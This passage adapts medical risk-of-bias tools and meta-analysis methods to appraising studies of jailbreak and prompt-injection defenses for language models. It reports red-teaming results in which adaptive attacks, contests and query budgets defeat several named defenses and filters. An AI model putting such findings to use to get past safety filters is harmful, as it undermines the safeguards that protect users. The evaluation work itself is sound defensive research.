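The form includes counts because zero successes in 20 requests and zero in 2,000 both give an ASR of 0 percent, but the second is much stronger evidence of a low rate. Reviewers may enter "not reported", but they should ask the authors for the missing information first. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation. Reviewers can seldom correct a mismatch afterward unless the researchers kept detailed logs.

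The false refusal rate and the ASR must be measured with the same defense settings. A paper might report its lowest ASR with a strict filter and its lowest false refusal rate with a lenient one, even though no single version of the filter achieved both. The method used to identify false refusals also needs checking, because keyword matching would count a helpful answer that begins with an apology as a refusal and would miss a polite reply that never answers the question.

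## Judging the risk of bias in a defense study

Once reviewers have recorded how a team ran its test on the extraction form, they can rate the risk of bias in the result. Medical reviewers rate randomized trials with Cochrane's *RoB 2*, the second version of a tool first released in 2008. Only part of it applies to jailbreak defenses. It has no item for the strength of the attack, and a stronger attack can raise the attack success rate (ASR) from near zero to above 90 percent.

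### How RoB 2 works

*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović et al., 2019) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomized trial would find. Bias is different from chance error, since a small trial can be unbiased and still give a result far from the truth. It is also different from "quality", a vaguer idea that can include good practices that don't affect bias, such as calculating the sample size in advance.

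Reviewers apply the tool to one result at a time. A heart drug trial might count deaths reliably but depend on doctors' impressions to measure chest pain, so the two results would deserve different ratings. For each result, reviewers work through five domains, which are stages at which bias can enter. Each domain has a few signaling questions, such as whether the researchers allocated patients at random. Reviewers answer each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information".

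"Probably yes" and "probably no" count the same as "yes" and "no". Reviewers should use "no information" only when they can't make a reasonable guess. Sterne and colleagues give the example of a large trial run by an experienced unit and published in a journal with strict word limits. The report doesn't explain how the researchers generated the allocation sequence, but Sterne and colleagues would still answer "probably yes" when asked whether it was random.

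An algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Reviewers can override this judgment if they give a reason. The overall rating is usually that of the worst domain, though "some concerns" in several domains can lead to a rating of high risk. Reviewers may also record the likely direction of the bias, but they shouldn't guess at it.

### Which of the five domains carry over

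Of the safeguards used in clinical trials, randomization has the weakest counterpart in defense studies. It keeps healthier patients from ending up mostly in one group, a problem that can't arise when the defended and undefended models get the same requests. But randomization does matter when people do the attacking. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which participants attacked prompt injection defenses and matching undefended challenges. In one scenario on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded without the filter PromptGuard and 23.8 percent succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks material can't have made the attack easier. The gap is more likely due to differences in who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted. Contestants didn't all attempt the same challenges, and they could keep refining an entry that already worked. Assigning them to challenges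 at random would have removed part of this problem.

The domain on deviations from the intended intervention covers patients who stop taking their pills or also receive another treatment. The equivalent question for a defense is whether it ran as its designers intended. *Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of six defenses that act on the user's input, included a defense that monitors conversations. The original publication didn't specify how the monitor should turn accumulated evidence into a decision to halt, so the audit team supplied its own rule, and the result applies to that version of the monitor. The team also ran SmoothLLM with random character swaps, although it reports that the published attack success rates below 1 percent came from two other ways of altering the text.

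Software crashes can remove requests from a study, much as dropout removes patients from a clinical trial. In the audit, 43 of 600 conversations under the Self-Denoised Smoothing defense ended in errors, and the reported mean ASR of 10.66 percent covers only the other 557. If the errors fell evenly across the models, the mean for all 600 could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 17 percent, depending on how many of the failed runs would have been jailbreaks. The undefended mean was 13.33 percent, so we can't tell whether the defense lowered or raised the ASR. A company might reasonably count a crash as a blocked attack, since the attacker got no answer, but it would then have to count a crash on a harmless question as a false refusal.

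In a defense study, RoB 2's domain on measuring the outcome applies to the judge of the model's responses. RoB 2 users ask whether outcome assessors knew which treatment each patient had received. A human judge who sees a filter's stock apology will know which version of the model produced it. Using a model as the judge avoids bias from a person's hopes for the defense, but the model's error rates may still differ between defended and undefended responses. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which catches false positives but not successes that the automated scoring missed.

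Selection of the reported result applies to defense studies almost unchanged. Reviewers compare the published analysis with the plan the researchers made before seeing the data. The audit team states that it fixed its predictions for each defense before inspecting the results. That statement would justify an answer of "probably yes", or "yes" if there were also a dated public copy of the predictions.

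RoB 2 doesn't allow reviewers to add domains. Sterne and colleagues left out the source of funding, although studies have linked it to trial results, because they expect it to affect results through the five existing domains.

### Why a diagnostic tool suits filters better

A filter sorts messages into harmful and harmless, much as a skin-prick test sorts people into allergic and not allergic. Medical reviewers appraise studies of diagnostic tests with QUADAS-2 (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). *Risks of bias and Applicability Judgements in Quadas-2*, a table from a review of skin-prick tests, lists its four domains: patient selection; the index test (the one under evaluation); the reference standard (the accepted way of establishing who has the disease); and flow and timing, which covers whether every patient got both tests and was included in the analysis. In a filter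 study, the messages correspond to the patients, the filter is the index test, and the judge or a human label is the reference standard.

Reviewers can use the questions about patient selection to find a weakness that RoB 2 would miss. They ask whether the researchers took a consecutive or random sample of patients and avoided comparing obviously sick people with healthy volunteers. Such a comparison makes a test look more accurate than it will be in a clinic. A filter study has the same flaw if it compares blunt requests for bomb instructions with questions about cooking. The filter will make most of its mistakes on messages between these extremes, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases.

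For the index test, reviewers ask whether the researchers chose the cutoff in advance. A team that tries nine cutoffs on the test messages and reports the best one will overstate how well the filter works on new messages.

The reference standard has to be independent of the index test. The judge in the audit was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that can also serve as a filter. If a study used one classifier with the same cutoff to filter replies and to judge them, the ASR would be zero however bad the classifier was, because any reply that passed the filter would also be judged safe.

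On the form reproduced in *The Quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies*, QUADAS-2 users also rate the risk of bias and, separately, their concern about whether the study applies to the review's question. RoB 2 users rate only the risk of bias. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), the successor to QUADAS-2 that the University of Bristol now recommends, keeps the two ratings separate. Its users rate each estimate of accuracy instead of the whole study, and an "analysis" domain replaces flow and timing. They also describe an ideal study for their question before they rate the real ones. For a filter, this might be a random sample of real traffic, labeled by people, together with attackers who match the protocol.

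Diagnostic tools have limits even for filters, because a filter that catches 90 percent of attacks adds little if the model behind it would have refused those attacks anyway. Reviewers still need the comparison with the undefended model. Safety training and added instructions don't classify messages, so most of the questions about the index test don't apply to them.

### An adapted tool

The tool below is adapted from RoB 2 and QUADAS-2. It is not a published instrument, and nobody has piloted it. A "yes" answer always indicates a lower risk of bias.

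| Domain | Signaling question | Nearest source |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test requests | Did the researchers use a whole existing set of requests, or a random sample of one? | QUADAS-2, patient selection |
| Overlap between tuning and test | Did they keep the test attacks and requests out of the defense's training and tuning? | QUADAS-2, index test |
| Undefended comparison | Did both versions of the model get the same requests, settings and attack budget? | RoB 2, randomization and deviations |
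| Judge | Do human labels from both versions show that the judge's errors are small and similar? | RoB 2, measurement of the outcome |
| Selective reporting | Does the report include every model, attack and setting that the researchers tested? | RoB 2, selection of the reported result |
| Authors' stake | Did people with nothing to gain from the defense's success choose and run the attacks? | None |

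A simple algorithm would rate "yes" or "probably yes" as low risk, "no information" as some concerns, and "no" or "probably no" as high risk. For the question about authors' stake, however, a "no" should raise only some concerns, because inventors can test their own defenses fairly, and rating all their studies as high risk would leave reviewers with little to compare.

Overlap between the jailbreaks used to develop a defense and those used to test it deserves its own risk-of-bias domain. RPO, for example, is an instruction with wording tuned against previously generated jailbreaks, so a low attack success rate (ASR) on the same jailbreaks may show only that the wording fits them.

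Including the authors' stake departs from the reasoning of Sterne and colleagues, and a reviewer who follows them strictly could drop it. The argument for keeping it is that the inventors of a defense choose the attacks used to test it, whereas the sponsor of a drug trial can't control how strongly the disease resists treatment. Readers can also seldom tell how long the inventors tried to break their own defense before they stopped.

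The hypothetical filter study draws 200 requests at random from one benchmark and tries each request once with the filter and once without it. The answers for the requests and the comparison are both "yes". If the report doesn't mention overlap, judge error or other settings, and the filter's developers ran the test, the study has some concerns in the other four of the six domains, and a strict reviewer would rate it as high risk overall. Many defense studies might get the same rating. The original Cochrane tool had the same drawback, since reviewers judged few trials to be at low risk. The answers to the separate questions may therefore be more useful than the overall rating.

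### How well raters agree

Two reviewers normally rate each study independently and settle their differences by discussion (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports*). Agreement between raters can be low. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters applied RoB 2 to one result from each of 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall judgment had a kappa of 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24), where 0 means raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. Agreement on the randomization domain was moderate.

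Kappa can be low even when raters often agree, if nearly all the results get the same rating. Still, 0.16 is poor for a tool whose designers added factual questions and an algorithm partly to improve agreement. The original tool did no better in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, which reports a kappa of 0.02 for overall ratings of physical therapy trials. The main cause was 45 trials that the Cochrane reviewers rated "high risk" and the outside reviewers rated "unclear".

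Reviewers of defense studies would face the same difficulty, because so many reports leave out information the tool requires. When a report doesn't mention overlap, one rater will answer "no information", while another who knows the team will answer "probably no". Written instructions for the topic may help. Four raters on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis reached no agreement on overall judgments in a practice round (kappa −0.15), and then wrote instructions on how to answer each question for that review. For defenses, the instructions would have to specify, for example, whether two differently worded versions of the same attack count as overlap. Reviewers should also publish their answers to each question, so that readers who disagree can work out a different rating.

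### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

None of the six questions covers the strength of the attack. The best-known evidence that attack strength matters is the retest of 12 defenses by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They posted their paper in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security 2026.

For each defense, the team picked the adaptive attack it thought most likely to succeed. One automated method received the methodology section of the defense's paper, and another could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The contest drew more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes.

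| Defense | Approach | Problem tested | Result under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Added instructions | Jailbreaks | 96 and 98% with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
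| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

The team tested only two methods as jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers (a training method from Zou and colleagues). The other ten results, and the whole contest, concern prompt injection. Citing the paper as proof that a dozen jailbreak defenses failed therefore overstates the number by ten.

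The results also don't show what share of all defenses would fail, because the team chose defenses to cover a wide range of techniques rather than sampling them at random. It skipped a family of prompt injection defenses in which the system plans its actions before reading any untrusted material, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Skipping them was a sensible use of testing effort, but including them would have improved the overall record. The team also warns that its figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", since the benchmarks, models and attacks varied. PIGuard's 71 percent is therefore not evidence that it protects better than RPO.

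The researchers' stakes in the results are more reassuring. People who publish attacks benefit when defenses fail, so a reviewer should look at their incentives too. But two members of the team helped break defenses they had written about. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors, had co-written the StruQ paper, and Sander Schulhoff had written the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the team cites. For RPO, the team quotes no undefended rate alongside the 96 and 98 percent, which would normally be a serious gap. It hardly matters here because the rate can't exceed 100 percent, so RPO can't have lowered it by more than four percentage points.

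MELON provides a rare measurement of how much knowing a defense helps an attacker. On one Llama model, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent when the attacker had the paper and the implementation.

The prompt injection tests also allow a direct comparison between an adaptive attack and a static test, which uses a fixed attack designed without considering the defense. The table gives ASRs for two of the four models.

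| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, PIGuard looks perfect in the static test, but its benefit in the adaptive test is only 29 points. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74 to 39 percent.

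A static test can also understate a defense's benefit, which is a less familiar problem than exaggerating it. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted the static attack without any defense, so a static test could not have found a benefit from adding one. Under adaptive attack, Spotlighting lowered the ASR from 75 to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that added instructions offered no improvement over the undefended model, which fits their other three models much better than this one. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and their attack varied a lot from run to run, so the 28-point gap may not last.

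Even a strong adaptive attack may fall short of the best possible one. In 29 scenarios that both the automated search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. This compares hundreds of people with a single automated run, so it doesn't show that a person is generally a better attacker than the search.

### The audit of input-side defenses

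*Breaking the Assumptions* adds evidence that is entirely about jailbreaks. The audit team tried 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models. The attackers didn't know about the defenses, so this was a static test too. However, the prompts were fluent ordinary text, and researchers had developed most of the five defenses against machine-generated strings with unusual features. The mean ASR was 13.33 percent with no defense and ranged from 10.66 to 16.00 percent across the five defenses.

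Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, so the defenses could lower ASR only on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, whose undefended ASR averaged 40 percent. On those two, three of the five defenses lowered the average by about eight points, and the other two raised it. An eight-point drop on two models would look like no effect in the six-model average. This comparison is post hoc and covers only two models, so it supports only a modest conclusion.

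The audit also reports that defenses backfired, with 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense scoring worse than the undefended model. Five of these involve Erase-and-Check or perplexity filtering. As the audit describes them, both methods flag suspicious prompts, which shouldn't make a model more likely to answer them. Yet DeepSeek-R1 went from no jailbreaks in 100 prompts to 11 with Erase-and-Check, a difference that chance would not easily produce. Something besides the defense probably differed between the two conditions. A reviewer using the adapted tool would have good reason to answer "probably no" to the question about the undefended comparison.

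The audit's main example of harm is SmoothLLM on Phi-4, where the rate rose from 24 to 38 percent. The p-value is about 0.03 without adjustment for the 30 combinations, and one or two results at that level would be unsurprising among that many. The audit calls this rise its largest effect for single prompts, but it also reports that Self-Denoised Smoothing cut Granite's rate from 56 to 28 percent, a change twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

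The audit reports that attacks spread over several messages had an ASR of 42.10 percent against the conversation monitor. It gives no undefended rate for those attacks, so reviewers can't tell from this figure whether the monitor helped. Reviewers can still appraise the monitor as a diagnostic test. It raised an alarm in 12 percent of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15 percent of those that didn't, so it was useless as a detector in this setting.

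### Bias or indirectness

Whether a weak attack biases a static test's ASR downward depends on the question the test is supposed to answer. In the invented filter study, the filter lowered the ASR by 45 percentage points against fixed attacks. Under the definition of Sterne and colleagues, the reviewer should compare this result with what a large, flawless version of the same study would find. If the requests were a fair sample and the judge was accurate, the same test on 20,000 requests would again find a fall of about 45 points. The result is therefore an unbiased answer to the narrow question of how much the filter helps against people who copy those attacks.

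The example protocol concerns an attacker who knows how the filter works and can make 1,000 attempts. Against a similar attacker, the defense's benefit in the invented example was only 10 points. The static result is a poor guide to that figure because of indirectness, a mismatch between what the study tested and the review's question. Even a flawless drug trial in healthy 30-year-olds can provide little evidence about how the drug will work in frail 80-year-olds. The audit team takes a similar view of the defense that it found was rebuilding attacks, accepting the published success rates as real but concluding that they describe a different kind of attack.

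A weak attack causes bias when the team claims to have used a strong one. Suppose a team says its attacker knows the filter and gets 1,000 attempts, but the team actually runs a generic attack, doesn't adjust it, and stops after 50 attempts. A flawless study of the same question would find a higher ASR. Overlap between tuning and test attacks also causes bias, even for the narrow question, if the team presents the result as protection against copied jailbreaks in general.

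Nasr and colleagues would probably find this too generous. They hold that a defense should be measured against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing budget. By that standard every measured ASR is biased downward, including their own 69 percent, measured in scenarios where contestants always found a successful attack. The standard makes sense for deciding whether a defense is secure, but it is less useful for rating studies because careless and careful tests would get the same rating.

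A reader who sees "low risk of bias" beside a static test may take it as an endorsement of the defense. Reviewers can avoid this by reporting ratings for risk of bias and applicability side by side, as users of QUADAS-2 do. A study that used a static test might then be rated "low risk of bias, serious concern about applicability".

### What follows for grading

GRADE, the scheme for rating certainty, treats risk of bias and indirectness as separate reasons to lower a rating, so reviewers should lower it only once for a weak attack. If the review asks about copied jailbreaks, a sound static test needs no reduction for attack strength. If it asks about an informed attacker, reviewers should lower the rating for indirectness, and the gap Nasr and colleagues found between static and adaptive results justifies a large reduction. For either question, reviewers should lower the rating for risk of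 bias if the study has overlap, a poor judge or an unfair comparison.

How much these flaws matter also depends on the claim under review. One verified successful attack is enough to show that a defense can be broken, so the choice of requests matters little for that claim. Estimating how much a defense helps requires a fair sample of requests and a comparison with the undefended model.

Neither retest directly answers the protocol's question about jailbreak filters. Nasr and colleagues tested filters only against prompt injection, and their automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which the protocol's attacker can't. The audit tested filters against jailbreaks, but its attackers knew nothing about the filters and didn't adapt.

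## Combining results across studies

After rating the studies, medical reviewers often combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that is more precise than any single study. An average is useful when the studies measure roughly the same effect. Tests of a jailbreak defense often don't, because a defense may stop nearly all the existing attacks that testers copy but almost none of the attacks they adapt to it.

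### How a meta-analysis works

Reviewers first put every result on the same scale. For outcomes that either happen or don't, a common choice is the risk ratio, here the attack success rate (ASR) with the defense divided by the ASR without it. A risk ratio of 1 means the defense made no difference, and 0.25 means it cut the ASR by three quarters. Reviewers average the logarithms of the ratios, because halving and doubling are equally far from no effect on a log scale, and then convert the average back to a ratio.

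More precise results get more weight. If an attack succeeds on a of n requests with the defense and on b of n without it, the variance of the log risk ratio is approximately

1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n.

The inverse-variance weight, w, is 1 divided by this number.

*An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) describes two models for averaging results across studies. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and it estimates the mean and variance of those effects. That variance is called τ² (tau squared), and each study's weight becomes 1 / (sampling variance + τ²). When τ² is much larger than the sampling variances, all studies get nearly the same weight.

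The most widely used estimate of τ², which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, starts from a statistic called Q. Reviewers square each result's distance from the fixed-effect average, multiply it by the study's weight, and add up the products. If k studies differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1. Reviewers convert any excess into

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw).

They also use the excess to calculate I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain:

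I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q.

### Three tests of one defense

In this invented example, three teams each test the same defense with 100 requests per arm. Two run static tests, and the third uses an adaptive attack.

| Test | Successes without defense | Successes with defense | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static A | 80 | 5 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.15) | 1.3% | 34% |
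| Static B | 60 | 2 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.5% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 90 | 88 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) | 98.2% | 35% |

The fixed-effect risk ratio is 0.93, so the defense appears to prevent about 7 percent of successful jailbreaks. The DerSimonian–Laird random-effects ratio is 0.13, which suggests it prevents 87 percent. Q is 61, but would be about 2 if the studies differed only by chance, and I² is 97 percent.

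The fixed-effect average is close to the adaptive result because it weights tests by precision, not by relevance. All three teams used the same number of requests, but a log risk ratio based on 88 successes is far more precise than one based on five, so the test in which the defense failed gets 98 percent of the weight. The random-effects average weights the three tests almost equally, so the two static tests together count for more than the adaptive one. If two more teams repeated static test A and got identical results, the random-effects ratio would drop to 0.10, even though the repeats would add no information about adaptive attackers.

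The 95 percent interval around the random-effects ratio runs from 0.01 to 1.44. Haghnejad and Farahati warn that such intervals are often too narrow when there are few studies, because they ignore the uncertainty in τ².

A prediction interval answers a different question, namely where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. On the log scale it is

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t depends on the number of studies. With only three studies, the usual choice of t is 12.7, and the interval runs from practically zero to more than a trillion. A risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the undefended ASR, so this interval rules out nothing. With 20 studies it would be more informative, but it would still assume that the next test resembles a random draw from the earlier ones. An attacker doesn't choose a method at random.

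The choice of scale matters too. The defense did better in static test B than in A by risk ratio, but better in A by percentage points, with a fall of 75 points against 58. The odds ratios are almost identical, at 0.013 and 0.014. A fixed-effect average of the percentage-point differences across all three tests gives a fall of 43 points, which gives a very different impression from a risk ratio of 0.93. The protocol should therefore name the scale before anyone sees the results.

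The variance formula also treats the two arms as separate groups, but most defense studies send the same requests to both. Reviewers who have the outcome for each request can use a paired formula. If the defense in the adaptive test stopped two attacks and let no new ones through, the paired variance would be about a tenth as large, which would raise that result's fixed-effect weight even further.

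### Average attackers and the strongest attacker

A company worried about weapons instructions has to plan for people who keep trying until something works. In the example, it needs the ASR under adaptive attack, which is 88 percent. If it applied the random-effects ratio of 0.13 to the undefended ASR of 90 percent, it would expect about 12 percent. The fixed-effect ratio gives a closer estimate, but only because of how the studies happened to be weighted.

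An average is useful to a company whose main problem is casual misuse by people who paste in old jailbreaks. Suppose that of 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, 950 are copied and 50 come from attackers who adapt. If the copied attempts succeed at the mean rates of the two static tests (70 percent without the defense and 3.5 percent with it), total successes fall from 710 to about 77. The risk ratio is 0.11, so the defense is well worth having. If half of the attempts were adaptive, successes would fall only from 800 to about 458, a ratio of 0.57.

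This average weights results by the mix of attackers, whereas a meta-analysis weights them by the precision of the studies. Companies rarely publish the mix, and it can change after a defense is deployed because people share the attacks that still work. The total also treats every success as equally harmful, but 44 of the 77 remaining successes come from the 50 adaptive attempts, and those attackers may well have the most dangerous aims.

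### Why published results resist pooling

Correia and colleagues asked whether the results of the 88 studies they reviewed were comparable, and they call the difficulty of comparing them the most important limitation of their review. Even the three papers that used the same model, attack, request set and metric reported different attack success rates without a defense. Other papers used different measures, such as the F1 score, and many didn't report how much the defense harmed ordinary performance.

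Defended ASRs are hard to interpret when studies have different ASRs without the defense. A defended rate of 4 percent is a large improvement on 80 percent but a modest one on 8 percent. The risk ratio accounts for each study's baseline, but this solves the problem only if the defense removes the same share of successful attacks at every baseline. That share may vary, because a filter adds little to a model that already refuses the attacks the filter catches.

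Rerunning an attack doesn't always show which baseline is right. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce some of the attack success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. They suggest that the original teams defined success differently, used other judges or tested older models that were easier to break.

Differences between models can be just as large within one laboratory. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested a defense that paraphrases each message, using 20 prompts per model. Successful jailbreaks fell from 9 to 1 on Llama 3.1 but rose from 10 to 12 on Mistral. The rise on Mistral could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two models.

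But part of that gap may come from the judge, which searched for stock refusal phrases and missed those typed with curly apostrophes. These were especially common in Llama 3.1's replies. On a larger set of prompts with no defense, the same judge put the ASR at 16.8 percent for Llama 3 and 40.8 percent for Llama 3.1, while a second judge put it at 17.2 and 18.4 percent. The whole gap would count as heterogeneity in I², whether the defense or the judge caused it.

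### Alternatives to a single average

The simplest alternative is to combine results separately for each class of attacker. In the invented example, the two static tests have a combined fixed-effect risk ratio of 0.05, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.11 and an I² of zero. The single adaptive test has a risk ratio of 0.98. These two ratios are much more useful than either overall average. However, dividing attackers too finely leaves many classes without tests. Three levels each of access, knowledge and budget make 27 classes, and few defenses have been tested that many times. The current literature can probably support no more than two or three broad classes, named in the protocol.

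For a company concerned with the strongest attacker, reviewers can instead report the highest credible ASR in each class. They need to define "credible" using specific criteria, such as a judge that people have checked, a budget within the limits of the class and a reasonable number of requests. Otherwise, the headline figure could come from the worst-run study in the review.

The highest ASR also rises with the number of attacks a team tries. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against Claude 3.7 Sonnet without any added defense, and the ASRs ranged from 1 to 79.5 percent. A team that picked one of the 13 at random would have reported 23 percent on average. The highest ASR would have averaged 43 percent with three random picks and 58 percent with six. A low maximum from a study with two attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defense is strong.

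Some of the rise is due to chance. Suppose 20 attacks all have a true ASR of 20 percent, and a team tries each on 100 requests. The highest measured rate will be around 27 percent on average. The team can correct for this by running the highest-scoring attack again on new requests. Reviewers should report the number of attacks next to the maximum, and compare the maximum with the defense to the maximum without it, using the same number of attacks and the same budget for both.

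Reviewers can also present the results in a structured table without calculating an average. Each row would give the attacker's access, knowledge and budget, the counts in both arms, the risk ratio and the risk-of-bias rating. Sorting the rows by class of attacker lets readers find the ones that match their own situation. Counting how often the defense helped is a poor summary of such a table because it leaves out the size of the effect. Xu and colleagues tested the filter LlamaGuard in 26 combinations of attack and model, and it lowered the ASR in 24 of them, but the reductions ranged from zero to 100 percent.

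Medical reviewers use network meta-analysis to compare drugs that nobody has tested against each other. If one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo, dividing A's risk ratio by B's gives an indirect comparison of A with B. Indirect comparisons would be very useful for jailbreak defenses, since most studies compare a new defense with no defense and few compare two defenses directly.

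The method assumes that the studies are alike in everything that changes the size of the effect. Static test A and the adaptive test in the invented example don't meet this assumption. Both tested the same defense, so the indirect risk ratio should be 1. The method instead gives 0.0625 / 0.978, or 0.06, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.15. A reader who thought the teams had tested two different defenses would conclude with high confidence that one was about 16 times as good as the other.

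Where some studies have compared two defenses directly, reviewers can check whether the direct and indirect results agree. But agreement is only partly reassuring, because all of the studies may have used the same weak attacks. The "no defense" condition also differs across studies in a way that a placebo doesn't, because models differ in their own safety training. Network meta-analysis seems defensible only for studies that share a class of attacker, a success criterion and a similar family of models. Once reviewers have restricted the analysis this way, running the missing comparison may be easier than estimating it.

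### Testing under a common protocol

In common-protocol testing, one team runs many defenses on the same models with the same requests, attacks and judge. The team makes new measurements, so it doesn't have to reconcile old ones. An early benchmark, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 18 defenses and found that their performance varied considerably with the style of jailbreak. Three larger studies followed in 2026. Xu and colleagues published their systematization in May, Luo and Han tested combinations of defenses in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* in September, and MLCommons released its benchmark in October.

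| | Xu and colleagues | Luo and Han | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ten models without added defenses; two of them with and without | Models with and without defenses | Whole systems with and without an attack |
| Attacks | 13 | 19, of which five against the defenses | 12, of which 11 in the results |
| Defenses | Five, one at a time | 15, alone and combined | None tested separately |
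| Harmful requests | 200 | 100, then 200 in a follow-up | 264 |

Only the first two of these studies test defenses. The MLCommons benchmark measures how much an attack worsens a system's behavior, and it includes no test of the same system without its safeguards.

Xu and colleagues published the reduction in ASR for each attack under five defenses, so readers can compare the average with the worst case. The table gives each defense's mean reduction across the 13 attacks, calculated from their results, and its smallest reduction for any one attack.

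| Defense | Mistral, mean | Mistral, smallest | Llama 3, mean | Llama 3, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 20% | 92% | 46% |
| CircuitBreaker | 71% | 23% | 77% | 24% |
| LlamaGuard | 69% | 21% | 58% | 0% |
| Aligner | 45% | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| SelfReminder | 31% | 0% | 91% | 62% |

Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads the model's internal activity, has the highest mean on both models. But on Llama 3, SelfReminder, which only adds an instruction to behave responsibly, has a better worst case than Hidden State Guard. A reviewer who reported only the means would miss this.

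A small percentage reduction matters most when the attack was strong to begin with. ActorBreaker, an attack spread over several messages, succeeded on 76 percent of requests against undefended Mistral. Hidden State Guard cut that by about a third, so roughly half of the requests still succeeded. The team let attacks that revise their inputs respond to the defended model, but kept each attack's original settings and didn't redesign any for a particular defense. An informed attacker could therefore probably do better than these worst cases.

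Luo and Han gave every attack of the same type an equal number of attempts per request, from five to 80, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. They also sent the harmful requests unaltered, with the same numbers of attempts. Across six undefended models, the success rate for these plain requests rose from 23 percent with five attempts to 37 percent with 80. On Vicuna, an older model, it rose from 58 to 98 percent, so an attack that scores 90 percent on Vicuna with 80 attempts does no better than sending the requests unaltered.

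They then measured how much each defense reduced the ASR, averaged over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The best single filter on incoming messages, WildGuard, reduced it by 80 percent, and the best combination they recommend reduced it by 97.4 percent. That combination uses two filters on the message, an added reminder and three filters on the reply. It lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 9 percent and added roughly two seconds to each. A lighter pair of filters reduced the ASR by 86.7 percent with no added delay.

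The recommended combinations also did well on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reductions of 85 to 100 percent. The heavier combinations wrongly refused 7 to 8 percent of 250 harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones, and the lighter pair refused 1.2 percent. Neither model refused any of these questions without the defenses.

These are good results against attackers who don't know about the defenses. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a specific defense. They argue that choosing attacks to suit each defense would look like cherry-picking. That is a fair concern, but giving an adaptive attacker the same budget against every defense would be just as even-handed and a much harder test.

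The averages could also hide a serious weakness. A mean reduction of 86.7 percent over five attacks could come from a defense that stops four of them completely but leaves the fifth with two thirds of its successes. The headline figures don't show whether this happened.

RPO, the optimized instruction that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, reduced the ASR by only 2.2 percent even under a common protocol without such attacks, and it lowered answer quality by 16 percent. Testing under a common protocol can therefore identify a weak defense, but it can't confirm that a defense is strong.

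**Whole systems.** The MLCommons benchmark covers eight systems with openly available weights, chosen mainly by number of downloads. The team sent each one 264 harmful requests, first as written and then altered by the attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The mean gap was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that some systems recognized the attack and that some failed to understand the altered request.

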